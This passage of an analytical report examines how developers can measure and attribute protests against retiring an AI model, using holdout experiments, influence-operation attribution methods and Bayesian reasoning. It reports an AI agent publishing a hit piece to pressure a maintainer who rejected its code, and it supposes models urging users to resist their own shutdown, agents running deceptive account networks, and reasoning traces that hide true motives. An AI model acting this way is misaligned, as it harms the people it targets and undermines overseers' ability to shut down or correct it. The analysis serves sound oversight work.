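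To measure that, the developer can use a holdout group, a randomly chosen set of users who don't get the thing whose effect it wants to know. Suppose that it gives 100,000 users the usual model and another 100,000 a version that never urges anyone to act on the retirement. After a month, 1.2% of the first group and 0.9% of the second have signed the petition. The difference and its 95% interval are

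$$(0.012-0.009) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.012\times 0.988}{100{,}000}+\frac{0.009\times 0.991}{100{,}000}} = 0.0030 \pm 0.0009$$

The model's urging therefore accounts for about 300 of the 1,200 signatures in the first group, with an interval of about 210 to 390. If all 80,000 names on the petition belonged to users like these, about 20,000 of them would have signed because the model urged them to. The experiment can't show whether Maria is one of them, and it doesn't show that these signers are insincere. Going by the results of Hackenburg and colleagues, many of them probably disliked the retirement already and needed prompting to sign.

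This calculation depends on three assumptions, and the easiest to satisfy is random assignment. If users could choose their version, the most devoted might choose the usual model, and the developer would mistake their devotion for the model's influence.

The two versions must also differ only in whether they urge action, which is hard to achieve. A model told never to mention petitions may become evasive whenever the retirement comes up, and annoyed users may sign because of that. The difference between the versions would then understate the effect of the urging. The developer can check for such side effects by giving both versions the same questions and looking for differences in the replies other than the urging.

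The remaining assumption is that users in one group don't influence those in the other. This is almost certainly false for a protest, because people who sign a petition tend to pass it on.

### What the Facebook experiment found about friends

The best precedent is an experiment that Facebook ran with outside researchers on the day of the 2012 US presidential election. About 254 million adult users were eligible (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *Social influence and political mobilization*). Facebook assigned 96% of them to see both a banner about voting and news-feed messages about friends who had voted, 1% to see neither, and the rest to see one or the other. In 13 states, the researchers matched about 15 million users to public voting records by name, state and date of birth, so they didn't have to rely on people's own reports of whether they had voted.

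Turnout was 74.08% among matched users assigned to both messages and 73.91% among those assigned to neither. Because the smaller group had only about 150,000 people, the 0.17-point difference could not be distinguished from chance, even though the larger group had 14.5 million. After adjusting for who had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.24 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44. A developer would have the same problem with too small a holdout group. If the second group in the petition example had 10,000 people instead of 100,000, the interval would run from about 100 to 500 signatures.

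Jones and colleagues counted everyone they had matched, including people who hadn't logged in. Some people assigned to the banner got a phone notification, which caused some of them to log in, so comparing only users who had logged in would have meant comparing different kinds of people. A developer could easily make this mistake by comparing only users who discussed the retirement, since the usual model may have raised the subject with people who would never have mentioned it. The developer should count everyone it assigned to each group, including those who never opened the app.

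Most of the extra votes came from friends. The researchers estimated that each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 points, and people had about five close friends. For each person whom the messages moved directly, the number of friends they moved was therefore

$$\frac{5 \times 0.10}{0.24} \approx 2$$

Scaled up, this gave about 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 from friends. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) estimated 60,000 and 280,000 for an earlier experiment during the 2010 congressional election.

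The researchers found this effect by comparing people who had different numbers of friends assigned to the banner. Comparing the two main groups could hardly have revealed it, because nearly everyone in both groups had friends who saw the banner. If the ratio of two to one also held for the petition, there would be about 600 signatures from friends on top of the 300. Some of those friends would be in the holdout group, so its 900 signatures would include some from people the model had reached indirectly, and the model's true share would be more than a quarter. Nobody knows whether the ratio holds for petitions. It could be higher, because sharing a petition link is easier than persuading a friend to go to the polls, or lower, because many people may keep their attachment to a chatbot private.

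Unlike Facebook, a chat developer usually doesn't know who its users' friends are, but it could assign each town or workplace to a single version so that most friends would be in the same group. This reduces the contamination but widens the confidence interval, because neighbours and colleagues resemble each other and 100,000 people in fifty towns therefore provide less information than 100,000 unrelated people.

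The developer also can't learn from this kind of experiment how the petition began. Suppose the model talked one user into starting it. Users in both groups could then sign it, and the difference between the groups would still be 300, even though there would have been no petition without that conversation. The developer would have to find the conversation in its records or ask the petition's founder for it.

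### Staggered rollouts

A developer that has decided to stop the urging for everyone can still measure its effect by making the change in stages. It assigns users to batches at random and stops the urging in one more batch each week. Suppose that 0.30% of users in each of two batches signed during the first week. The developer then stops the urging only in batch A, and 0.20% of its remaining users sign in the second week, compared with 0.28% in batch B. The signing rate fell by 0.02 percentage points where the urging continued and by 0.10 where it stopped, so the urging had raised the weekly rate by about 0.08 points.

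This is easier to defend than leaving half the users with a model that the developer believes is manipulating them. It is less precise because some users will still sign after they switch, influenced by the old version. All users must also get the same news each week. If the developer switched one country at a time and a national newspaper covered the petition, the coverage could obscure the effect of the switch.

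Either design requires finding out which users signed, but giving an AI company a list of the customers who oppose it would be a bad way to do this. If the petition's organisers agree, an independent party could match the users' email addresses with the petition's and report only the totals for each group. The organisers may well refuse, particularly if they expect the developer to use the result against them.

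### Missing records

Users can delete their chats, and developers may erase old ones on a schedule, so the surviving chats may be a biased sample. The OpenAI replays covered only users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and API use. A similar search during a shutdown dispute would miss a company that built a reading tool for blind customers on the model, as well as the users who care most about privacy. A developer that wants to keep records of what the model said should decide which ones to keep, and tell users, before it announces the retirement. It also has to set up holdout groups before the protest ends.

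Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may leave no central records. Their conversations are scattered across private computers and many hosting companies, and the original developer can't assign users to groups. Replay tests are easier, though, because any university can run the same weights. Researchers would still have to find out which modified versions people used and what instructions those versions had.

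### The developer's interest and outside access

The developer has a stake in the result. If it concludes that its model stirred up the protest, it has a reason to discount 80,000 complaints about its own decision. It may also prefer the opposite result, because a company that sells chatbots won't want to announce that one of them manipulates customers. Either way, it can influence the result without falsifying anything, by choosing what counts as urging, which conversations to replay or which model to use for comparison.

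The developer can limit this by publishing its definitions and planned analysis before it looks at the results. Williams and colleagues partly did this when they preregistered their hypotheses and fixed their GPT-5.4 predictions before looking at the real rates, although the predictions included a change to the method made after the model's release. They also reported that their forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Even with a published plan, outsiders rely on the developer for the data.

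Outsiders can do part of the work without private records. OpenAI had five of its models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Estimates based on these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private ones. An outside team that still has access to the model under review could add a message about the retirement to such conversations and replay them with that model. This would show how the model tends to respond, but not what it told Maria.

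In its June 2026 account of the method, OpenAI acknowledges that developers have better access to representative conversations than outside auditors do, and suggests better public datasets to narrow the gap. Such datasets would help with testing models in general, but they wouldn't contain the private conversations behind a particular petition. Users could donate their chat histories, but the most willing may be people who believe the model is innocent or who want to expose it.

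A developer's promise to let in outside evaluators therefore helps only if it covers stored conversations from the weeks of the protest, the model's standing instructions and the assignment of users to groups. The conversations can stay on the developer's computers. The evaluators could run their own classification questions there and receive only counts, with permission to check a sample of conversations from users who have agreed. They also need to know which records are missing and be free to publish results the developer dislikes.

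## Attributing a campaign to an AI, its operator or a sponsor

Suppose the platform checks its login records and tells the developer that one party controls forty of the accounts promoting the petition. The developer then knows that part of the campaign is coordinated and deceptive, but not whether a devoted fan, a company that depends on the model or an AI agent is behind it. Investigations often get no further than this. For example, nobody established who sent the bot responses to the UK's vaping consultation.

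### How investigators attribute influence operations

The best-developed methods come from research on state propaganda. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts the evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence means traces such as IP addresses, website registrations and payments. Behavioural evidence covers how a campaign operates, such as when its accounts post and whom they re-share. Contextual evidence includes the content, the political situation and who stands to gain. Investigators can find each kind in open sources, companies' private data or classified intelligence. They should also consider whether naming a culprit is lawful and proportionate.

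*A Framework for Attribution of Information Influence Operations* (Palmertz, Isaksson and Pamment, 2025) developed this approach further, and *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) tested it on Russian campaigns about Ukraine. One of their examples shows how investigators combine weak clues. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for websites RT was using to evade the ban. They counted a site as RT's only if at least two technical indicators matched, such as the IP address and the Google Analytics ID, which sites share when they send their visitor data to the same account.

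Payment records are often the strongest evidence, according to Smith and colleagues, because payments are harder to disguise than content or behaviour. They are also the hardest evidence to get, since they usually belong to private companies and only the police can demand them. The developer might see who paid for its own model, but not who paid for the forty accounts.

Published attributions are often less independent than they look. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 research reports on influence operations. Only 19 made their own attribution, while 26 repeated someone else's and 10 added evidence to an existing one. The original attribution often came from a platform that didn't publish its technical data. If six newspapers and two think tanks blame the same sponsor for the petition, the developer should find out whether they all relied on the same platform's attribution.

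The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, has a simpler tool called the exposure matrix, which sorts channels into four categories by their connection to a state. It dates from March 2025, when EEAS (2025) used it to map the infrastructure that Russia and China use for foreign interference. A year later, EEAS (2026) sorted about 3,000 of the channels that recurred most often in its 2025 cases into the same categories. Official state channels made up 2.5%, state-controlled outlets 7%, state-linked channels 4.5% and state-aligned channels 86%. State-aligned channels help spread a state's message, but the EEAS hasn't attributed them to anyone.

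The "aligned" category would be useful in a shutdown dispute. An account that repeats the model's arguments against being retired is aligned with the model, but so is every fan who agrees with those arguments. The developer would need further evidence, such as shared logins or payments, before calling the account linked or controlled.

The EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents it recorded in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China. It left the other 65% unattributed, although these showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. The number of incidents involving AI rose to 147, from 41 the year before. Because state campaigns now routinely use AI, finding it in a campaign is little reason to think an AI was in charge.

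### Stating how sure one is

Investigators usually report their confidence in words, and the same word can mean different things. Smith and colleagues compare several scales that run from 0 to 100. A score of 70 is "high confidence" on Microsoft's scale but "medium" on the one used in STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data. A developer that receives a report expressing "high confidence" should ask for the numerical score.

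Different claims about one campaign can also need different levels of confidence. Smith and colleagues recommend giving a range, because an investigator may be sure who runs a government's official account but unsure about the anonymous accounts that amplify it. In the petition case, the developer might be almost certain that one party controls the forty accounts, fairly confident that this party used an AI agent, and very unsure whose idea the campaign was.

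### A scale for how much the AI decided

To describe a state's responsibility for a campaign, Smith and colleagues adapt a ten-step scale that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. It runs from attacks that a government forbids and helps to stop, through attacks it ignores, encourages or orders, to attacks its own staff carry out. They conclude with high confidence that one campaign about corruption in Ukraine was somewhere between "state-shaped", where outsiders run the campaign with some state support, and "state-coordinated", where the state coordinates them. This is more informative than a yes or no on whether Russia did it.

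A similar scale for AI could record the most important thing that the AI decided.

| The AI's part | What people decided | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the text | The aim, the tactics and when to post | Drafts in chat logs; a person logging in to post them |
| Ran accounts on a person's orders | The aim and the tactics | Action records of software posting; instructions that specify what to post and when |
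| Chose the tactics under a person's aim | The aim | Instructions that give only a goal; action records in which the agent picks the methods |
| Chose the aim | Perhaps only to run the agent | Complete instructions without this goal; no message from a person suggesting it |

An AI that chose the aim and then hired people to write the posts would still belong in the last row.

An investigator needs the agent's action records or the platform's login data to find out whether the AI only wrote the posts or also ran the accounts. The posts look the same whether a person or a program published them.

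The system prompt is the best evidence of who chose the tactics. An instruction to "publish these twelve messages at noon" leaves the agent almost no choice of tactics, while "get the retirement cancelled" lets it choose nearly all of them. Who created the accounts, and when, is also evidence. If a person registered forty accounts by hand in March and connected the agent in April, that person had probably already planned to use false identities. If the agent registered them an hour after noting that the petition was growing slowly, it more likely chose the tactic itself.

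Showing that an AI chose the aim is much harder, because it means showing that no person did. An investigator would need every instruction the agent received, including its memory files and messages from other programs, since a single missing line could contain the aim. Payments and timing can help rule out the AI as the source. If someone bought advertising for the petition on Monday and the agent first mentioned the retirement on Wednesday, a person probably had the aim first. If the agent mentioned the retirement before anyone bought advertising, that is weaker evidence that the AI chose the aim, because a person could have given the instruction by phone or in a deleted message.

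Broad instructions make the last two rows hard to tell apart. An agent told to "look after our customers" might decide that this includes fighting the model's retirement. A reasonable test is whether the person who wrote the instruction would recognise the campaign as something they asked for.

The developer can give a probability for each row. Suppose it thinks there is a 95% chance that an AI at least wrote the text, 80% that it at least ran the accounts, 45% that it at least chose the tactics and 10% that it chose the aim. The chance that the AI chose the tactics but not the aim is then 45 − 10 = 35%. A headline calling this "an AI-run campaign, 80% likely" would be defensible, but most readers would take it to mean that the AI chose the aim, which the developer considers only 10% likely.

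Healey's scale is also useful for judging people's responsibility, which is a separate matter. He argues that a state bears some responsibility for attacks from its territory even if it didn't commission them. Similarly, the person who runs an agent could have ordered a campaign, encouraged it, noticed and ignored it, or tried to prevent it with inadequate safeguards. Even if the AI chose the aim, a person could still be to blame for leaving it running.

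### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, which belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent had searched his past contributions for evidence of hypocrisy and accused him of selfishness.

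The agent was publicly pressuring a person to reverse a decision, though not one about a shutdown. The case also shows how much outsiders can infer before anyone comes forward. On February 12, Willison (2026) judged that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the agent was running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, partly because of the crustacean emoji on its profile. He thought it was autonomous enough to have answered the rejection with the blog post. But 404 Media still called it an "alleged AI agent" in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and nobody had yet claimed responsibility.

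The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh reproduces the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. In it, the operator says the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, and says they only told the agent afterwards to "act more professional".

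The operator also published the agent's "soul" document, a plain text file describing its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down if it was right and not to be an asshole. It contained none of the tricks that people normally use to get around a model's safeguards.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI.

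Much of his evidence bears on whether an AI wrote the post, not on who wanted it written. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break, produced posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched them, and wrote in a very different style from the operator. All of this counts against a person having done the work by hand. It hardly separates the other two explanations, because the operator could have typed "write a post attacking him" in five seconds and left the rest to the agent. Even perfect proof that an AI wrote the post would only remove the 5%, raising the chance that it acted on its own to

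$$\frac{75}{75+20} \approx 79\%$$

The evidence on who ordered the attack is weaker. The agent wrote on GitHub that it received corrective guidance only after the incident. It later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like the work of a troll. But the operator is anonymous, has a reason to play down their involvement, and could have invented the soul document. A matching copy on the agent's blog adds little support, because the operator could post there too. Shambaugh had no record of what the agent did outside GitHub. His 75% estimate seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the operator's own account.

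Two details of the setup would make any similar investigation harder. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A developer that searched its own records would find at most part of that activity. The soul document also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared, so the agent may have written that instruction itself. An investigator would need every version of the file.

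If the operator's account is true, the agent chose its own tactics to pursue a goal the operator had set. The operator wanted it to contribute code, and the post put pressure on Shambaugh, who was refusing its code. One could also argue that punishing Shambaugh had become a separate goal, since the operator would hardly have seen the attack as part of the job. The operator's responsibility is easier to judge, because the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

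How autonomously a model acted matters more to a decision about shutting it down than to the campaign's victim. If a person ordered the campaign, another model would probably have carried it out too, but if the model started it unasked, that is a reason to worry about the model. Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters to safety researchers but changes little for everybody else, which is fair from the victim's point of view, because such attacks are now easy to launch and hard to trace either way.

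### People behind the agents

Anthropic reported a less ambiguous case in 2025, in which an influence-for-hire service used its Claude models. People set the aims and Claude decided when the service's accounts should comment on or like posts, which on the scale above counts as choosing some of the tactics under a person's aim. Calling this an AI campaign would leave out the people who mattered most. "The operator" would also be too vague, because such a service has both clients who want a result and staff who deliver it.

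Nobody reading the posts could have known that Claude was choosing when to comment. A like looks the same whether an employee or a model decided on it. In a shutdown protest, the company whose model made such decisions may therefore be the only one able to detect them, provided the campaign used that company's own service.

The opposite mistake is to credit an AI with something a person did. The best-known example is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. 404 Media found a huge amount of clearly human activity there being passed off as impressive AI behaviour. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that 54% of the activity came from people posing as bots, but says it is unclear whether they were prompting agents or doing something more manual.

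Timing is one way to look for a person's involvement. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person who keeps prompting it will disturb the pattern. The usual measure of irregularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

If an agent's posts are 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours apart, the result is about 0.02. If they are 0.5, 1, 10.5 and 4 hours apart, the mean is still four hours, but the result is about 1.

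The timing of posts is a sensible clue, but it can easily mislead. An agent that answers replies as they come in will post irregularly with nobody prompting it, and a person can write a message in advance and schedule it. MJ Rathbun's operator had the agent create scheduled reminders for almost everything, including checking for mentions, so a regular pattern would have reflected the operator's setup. At best, timing can show whether someone was prompting an agent that week, but not who gave the agent its aim.

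### Shared tools and many copies

Two campaigns that use the same tools may be unrelated. Smith and colleagues describe a website linked to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late founder of a Russian troll farm. Its IP address also hosted about 1,700 other sites, and they treat the address as suspicious only in combination with other evidence. AI agents share even more, since thousands may run on the same cloud service with the same agent software and default personality file. If a phrase from that file appears in two agents' posts, it doesn't show that their operators are connected.

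A model is also not a single actor in the way a company is. Forty accounts running on the same model might belong to one agent with forty identities or to forty people who each asked their own copy for help. In simulations by Orlando and colleagues, copies with a common goal could act alike even when they couldn't identify their teammates. Attributing a campaign to a model could therefore mean that the campaign followed one plan, that many copies shared a tendency, or only that many people used the same popular writing tool.

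Smith and colleagues distinguish degrees of precision in a similar problem. An investigator may be able to name only the country a campaign came from, or an organisation in it, or the individuals and the authority they acted under. For an AI, the least precise finding would be that the campaign's accounts used a certain model. A more precise one would identify the customer account that ran the agent, and the most precise would also identify the person who controlled that account and the instructions they gave. Investigators can probably reach only the first finding from public posts, and if anyone can download the model, there may be no customer account to find.

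### False flags

Pamment and Smith warn that an operation can be designed to look like another actor's work. A person who wants the model gone could run a clumsy campaign in its favour and wait for somebody to expose it. The developer would then seem to have proof that the model manipulates the public, and the genuine protesters would look like its accomplices. Such a campaign needn't cost much. In one test they cite, researchers bought more than 50,000 fake social media engagements for €300, and 80% of the accounts involved were still active a month after the researchers reported them.

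People who want to save the model have reasons to deceive as well. They could write a moving plea and publish it as the model's own words, since readers might feel more sympathy for an AI that begs for its life than for a customer who misses it. They could also create obviously fake accounts that demand the shutdown, to make real supporters of the shutdown look like bots.

Evidence from the text can't expose a careful false flag. If the impostor has the model under review write the posts, they will carry its real watermark and stylistic fingerprint. Leaked instructions are also weak evidence, because anyone can write a system prompt. Records that an impostor can't easily alter, such as the model company's logs, payment records and the platform's registration data, are stronger evidence. But even these identify only whoever held the account, who may have stolen it or acted for someone else.

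An investigator should also be suspicious of clues that are too convenient. If a false account announces which model it runs on and says it is fighting for its survival, someone may have planted those clues to implicate the model. But real operators are sometimes that careless, and MJ Rathbun never hid that it was an AI, so an obvious clue doesn't prove a false flag either.

### When the agent explains itself

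Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but a saved copy of that text may leave out what really caused the action, even if it reads like a confession. For example, a model can act because of a line in its instructions and give a more respectable reason.

Suppose an agent campaigned against the model's retirement, and its reasoning refers only to the blind users who would suffer. Its instructions, however, included a line telling it to protect its company's investment in the model. An investigator could restart the agent from the same point 200 times with that line and 200 times without it. If the agent starts a campaign 60 times with the line and twice without it, the line was the main cause, even though it never appeared in the agent's reasoning. The investigator would then attribute the campaign to a person's aim.

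Like a replay test, this needs the original setup, which would be hard to recreate for an agent that switched between models, as MJ Rathbun did. It also can't recover deleted messages. Still, it is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, and much better than an answer the agent gives afterwards, when it may have only its notes to rely on.

### Why "who benefits" doesn't settle it

Asking who benefits is a normal part of attribution. Microsoft's *MTAC Attribution Model for Influence* (2024) uses contextual and behavioural evidence to help determine which actor might gain from an operation. This approach works best when few actors would gain, such as when hundreds of new accounts all praise one government's policy in a small border dispute.

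Many parties can benefit from a campaign against a model's shutdown. If a campaign overturns a regulator's shutdown order, the model stays in service, the developer keeps its revenue, users keep a tool or companion they value, and companies that built products on the model avoid the cost of replacing it. Since all of them benefit, the benefit to the model is no more reason to suspect it than to suspect the others. If the developer chose to retire the model, the developer has less motive to campaign, but the motives of its users and business customers are unchanged.

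The model's motive is also the least certain. A company that would lose £10 million clearly has an interest in the outcome, but it is unclear whether a model has interests at all. Someone who starts by asking who benefits may assume that the model wants to survive and then treat the campaign as evidence that it does, which is circular.

A campaign's specific demands can be better evidence of who is behind it than its opposition to the shutdown. Free access for everyone would please users but cost the developer money. Dropping a regulator's fine would mostly help the developer, and a two-year extension for business contracts would mostly help companies that built on the model. If forty false accounts all push for the contract extension, the developer should look at its business customers first, though a sponsor who expects this could add a few popular demands as cover.

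## Deciding when the source remains uncertain

Two weeks before the retirement date, the developer may have the results of a recontact check, a graph of suspicious accounts and a partial answer from the platform, but still not know who directed the forty accounts. It can turn this evidence into a rough probability and also look for a way to decide without knowing who was behind the protest.

### Combining the evidence

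Bayes' rule gives the standard way to update a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer starts with a 1% chance that an AI-directed campaign produced much of the opposition, or odds of 1 to 99. The platform then reports that one party runs all forty accounts through AI agent software. The developer judges this report 20 times as likely if there is an AI-directed campaign as if there isn't. The odds become 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

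An analyst then notices a second signal, with a likelihood ratio of 5 on its own. If it is independent of the first, the odds become 100 to 99 and the probability rises to about 50%. If the first signal already implied the second, the probability stays at 17%.

Suppose the second signal is that all forty accounts switched to a new argument overnight. This adds almost nothing, because the developer already knows that one party runs the accounts with one program, and such accounts would often switch together whoever chose the aim. An attack on the retirement before anyone outside the company had heard about it would add more, because shared control doesn't explain that. Many real signals fall in between. If the second signal still has a ratio of 2 after allowing for the first, the probability rises to 29%.

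The full formula for two signals makes the difference visible:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2)}{P(\bar H\mid E_1,E_2)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid \bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\bar H)}$$

*H* stands for an AI-directed campaign, *H* with a bar for any other explanation, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ for the two signals. For the last fraction, the developer has to estimate how likely the second signal is given the first.

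"Everything else" is also easy to get wrong because it includes both human astroturfing and sincere protest. Suppose the platform had reported only that one party controls the forty accounts, without mentioning agent software. The numbers in the table are invented, and each explanation refers to the main source of the protest.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of finding such a network | Probability after |
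|---|---|---|---|
| Independent public concern | 50% | 2% | 18% |
| Openly organised human campaign | 30% | 2% | 11% |
| Model-induced protest | 14% | 2% | 5% |
| Astroturfing | 5% | 60% | 55% |
| AI-directed campaign | 1% | 60% | 11% |

The network is 30 times as likely to appear in an AI-directed campaign as in a sincere protest. Using that ratio alone would put the chance of an AI-directed campaign at 23%, about twice the correct figure, because it ignores the possibility of a hidden human sponsor. Such a sponsor could set up the network just as easily, and accounts for most of the probability.

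### Where a starting probability could come from

No AI-directed campaign against a shutdown has been publicly confirmed, so the developer can't look up how often they happen. A record with no cases still gives a rough upper limit. If developers had retired 60 models with no known campaign, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, since that rate would produce no cases in 60 about one time in twenty. But this assumes that any campaign would have been noticed. If investigators would catch only one campaign in four, the limit rises to about 20%. Many of the 60 models would probably also have been too weak to run a campaign, so their retirements are weak evidence of what a newer model would do.

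The developer can also estimate the chance of each step and multiply them. It might put the chance that the model could reach the public outside its chats at 30%, the chance that it would then try to start a campaign unasked at 5%, and the chance that this would go unnoticed for weeks at 40%. The chance of all three is then 0.6%. The 5% is close to a guess, though, and shutdown tests can't improve it much because they differ so much from real retirements.

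Similar disputes provide better evidence for estimating the probability of a human sponsor. TobaccoTactics' *TPD* describes a 2010 European Commission consultation on tobacco rules that drew over 85,000 responses, compared with about 350 for the average EU consultation. An analysis suggested that the largest share came from the tobacco industry's side. If a protest could save an industry a lot of money, investigators should therefore start with a fairly high probability of organised commercial involvement, but this is no reason to raise the probability that an AI is directing the protest.

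Very large responses are also becoming more common. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, two former US federal officials, Marcum and Paine (2026), counted the comments agencies published on Regulations.gov. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025, mostly because a few proposals attracted huge, mobilised responses.

Because the starting probability is so uncertain, the developer should try several.

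| Starting probability | After evidence with a ratio of 20 | After evidence with a ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 51% | 84% |

Two reasonable people could see the same strong evidence and put the probability that a campaign is AI-run at 9% and 84%, because they started from different estimates. They should each write down their starting estimate before seeing the evidence, so that they aren't tempted to choose one afterwards that gives the answer they prefer. They should also check whether the developer would act differently at 2% than at 51%, because if not, they don't need to resolve the disagreement.

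### The cost of each mistake

The developer can make two mistakes. It can dismiss genuine opposition as an AI campaign, or it can give in to an AI campaign that it took for genuine opposition. If *D* is the cost of the wrongful dismissal, *M* is the cost of the missed campaign and *p* is the probability that the campaign is AI-directed, then discounting the opposition makes sense when

$$p > \frac{D}{D+M}$$

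If wrongly dismissing a genuine protest is four times as bad as missing an AI-run campaign, the developer should be over 80% sure that the protest is a campaign before discounting it. If missing a campaign is nine times as bad as wrongful dismissal, 10% is enough. Given the same evidence and a 17% probability of a campaign, the developer should therefore treat the protest as real in the first case and discount it in the second.

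The developer rarely has to accept or reject the whole protest, although the formula assumes it does. The formula also doesn't show who is harmed by each mistake. If the developer wrongly dismisses genuine opposition, users bear most of the harm, because they lose both the model and their say. If it misses a pressure campaign and the model is dangerous, most of the harm falls on the people the model hurts, many of whom may never have used it. The developer bears only part of the harm in either case, so it shouldn't set *D* and *M* alone.

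### A disputed accusation: the EU tobacco-tax consultation

In September and October 2025, the European Commission asked the public about plans to raise minimum taxes on tobacco and introduce EU-wide taxes on e-cigarettes. Most of the 18,480 responses opposed the plans. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *A public consultation on the revision of the tobacco taxation directive* (2025), the anti-lobbying firm Impact Unfiltered concluded that actors linked to the tobacco industry had generated about half of the responses automatically. Its evidence included nearly 8,000 responses arguing that higher taxes would encourage illicit trade and over 6,000 mentioning harm reduction. The director of an anti-smoking group added that thousands of people had made the illicit-trade argument during office hours.

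None of this is strong evidence of bots. Many smokers know about the black market, and a shopkeeper who sells tobacco might well fill in a form at work. An earlier European Commission consultation was also one-sided, with 6,908 of 7,686 respondents (90%) opposing excise duties on e-cigarettes. That consultation may have had organised campaigns too, but it makes a lopsided result in 2025 much less surprising.

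David Boublil, a Commission official, was later more cautious. He said that some contributions had "probably been submitted in a coordinated manner" and didn't necessarily represent individual opinions (Ressese, 2026, *Health groups*). Joachim Verheyen of Impact Unfiltered went further, suggesting that the Commission disregard the results. Even if half the responses had been automated, disregarding them all would have discarded about 9,200 responses from real people.

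Clearing The Air, the harm reduction website that found no sign of bots, also has an interest in the answer. The Critic adds that the site found "harm reduction" and "illicit trade" in fewer than 1,500 responses each. Impact Unfiltered may have counted arguments in any wording or language, while Clearing The Air counted the phrases themselves, which would explain much of the gap. Respondents also had to create an account with an email address and two-factor verification, which makes a crude bot attack harder but not impossible. Clearing The Air agreed that there was some coordination, in that consumers and retailers had shared the link and a few had suggested what to write.

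University of Bath researchers reached a different conclusion about repetition. Their conference abstract, *Patterns of influence in EU tobacco tax directive consultation* (2026), reports that a search of 18,477 responses found several large groups of nearly identical texts, especially in countries with active tobacco or nicotine lobbies. The abstract gives no counts and doesn't claim that bots were involved. The researchers are more independent than either campaigner, but they aren't neutral, since they work in tobacco control. The university links an earlier paper, *Analysis of submissions to the EU's public consultation on tobacco traceability* (2020), to a Bloomberg project, and The Critic says Michael Bloomberg's money also paid to train Impact Unfiltered's staff.

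Together, these accounts make coordination very likely but don't prove mass automation. Ressese quotes several organisations that took part in the consultation and wanted the Commission to publish its evidence. They had an interest in the result, but their demand was fair, because respondents can't answer a suspicion about "some contributions" without knowing which ones.

Psychological research gives another reason to be careful. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that people overestimated how common bots were, and did so even more after seeing some. In five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) found that politicians kept more support after a scandal if they dismissed the story as misinformation. This worked against written reports but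 largely failed against video. Most protest against a model's retirement is written, so a developer might expect the same tactic to work, although these experiments were about scandals, not petitions.

A developer that thinks part of a protest is fake should publish how many messages it has discounted and why, and give the senders a way to object.

### When the shutdown is about safety

Failing to recognize an AI-run campaign does relatively little harm if the developer is retiring the model to save money. The developer might pay to run the old model for another six months. The greater harm may be that other models, or the people who run them, learn that such pressure works.

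Delay is much more expensive if a regulator ordered the shutdown because the model is dangerous. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident in any week it stays online. Over six weeks, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^6 \approx 11\%$$

Even if all 80,000 signatures are genuine, the 2% figure doesn't change and the model is just as dangerous, so the regulator has little reason to wait while they are checked. The regulator can use the signatures to estimate how many people need help with the transition, and it can work on that after the model is offline. It should wait only for evidence about the danger. If a hospital's engineers write that the regulator has misread a test, the regulator has reason to look at the test again, even if a chatbot drafted their letter.

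This reasoning is also risky because officials can describe almost any shutdown as a safety measure and then treat all opposition as irrelevant. The shutdown order should therefore name the danger and give the evidence for it, so that opponents have something specific to dispute.

### TikTok's calls to Congress

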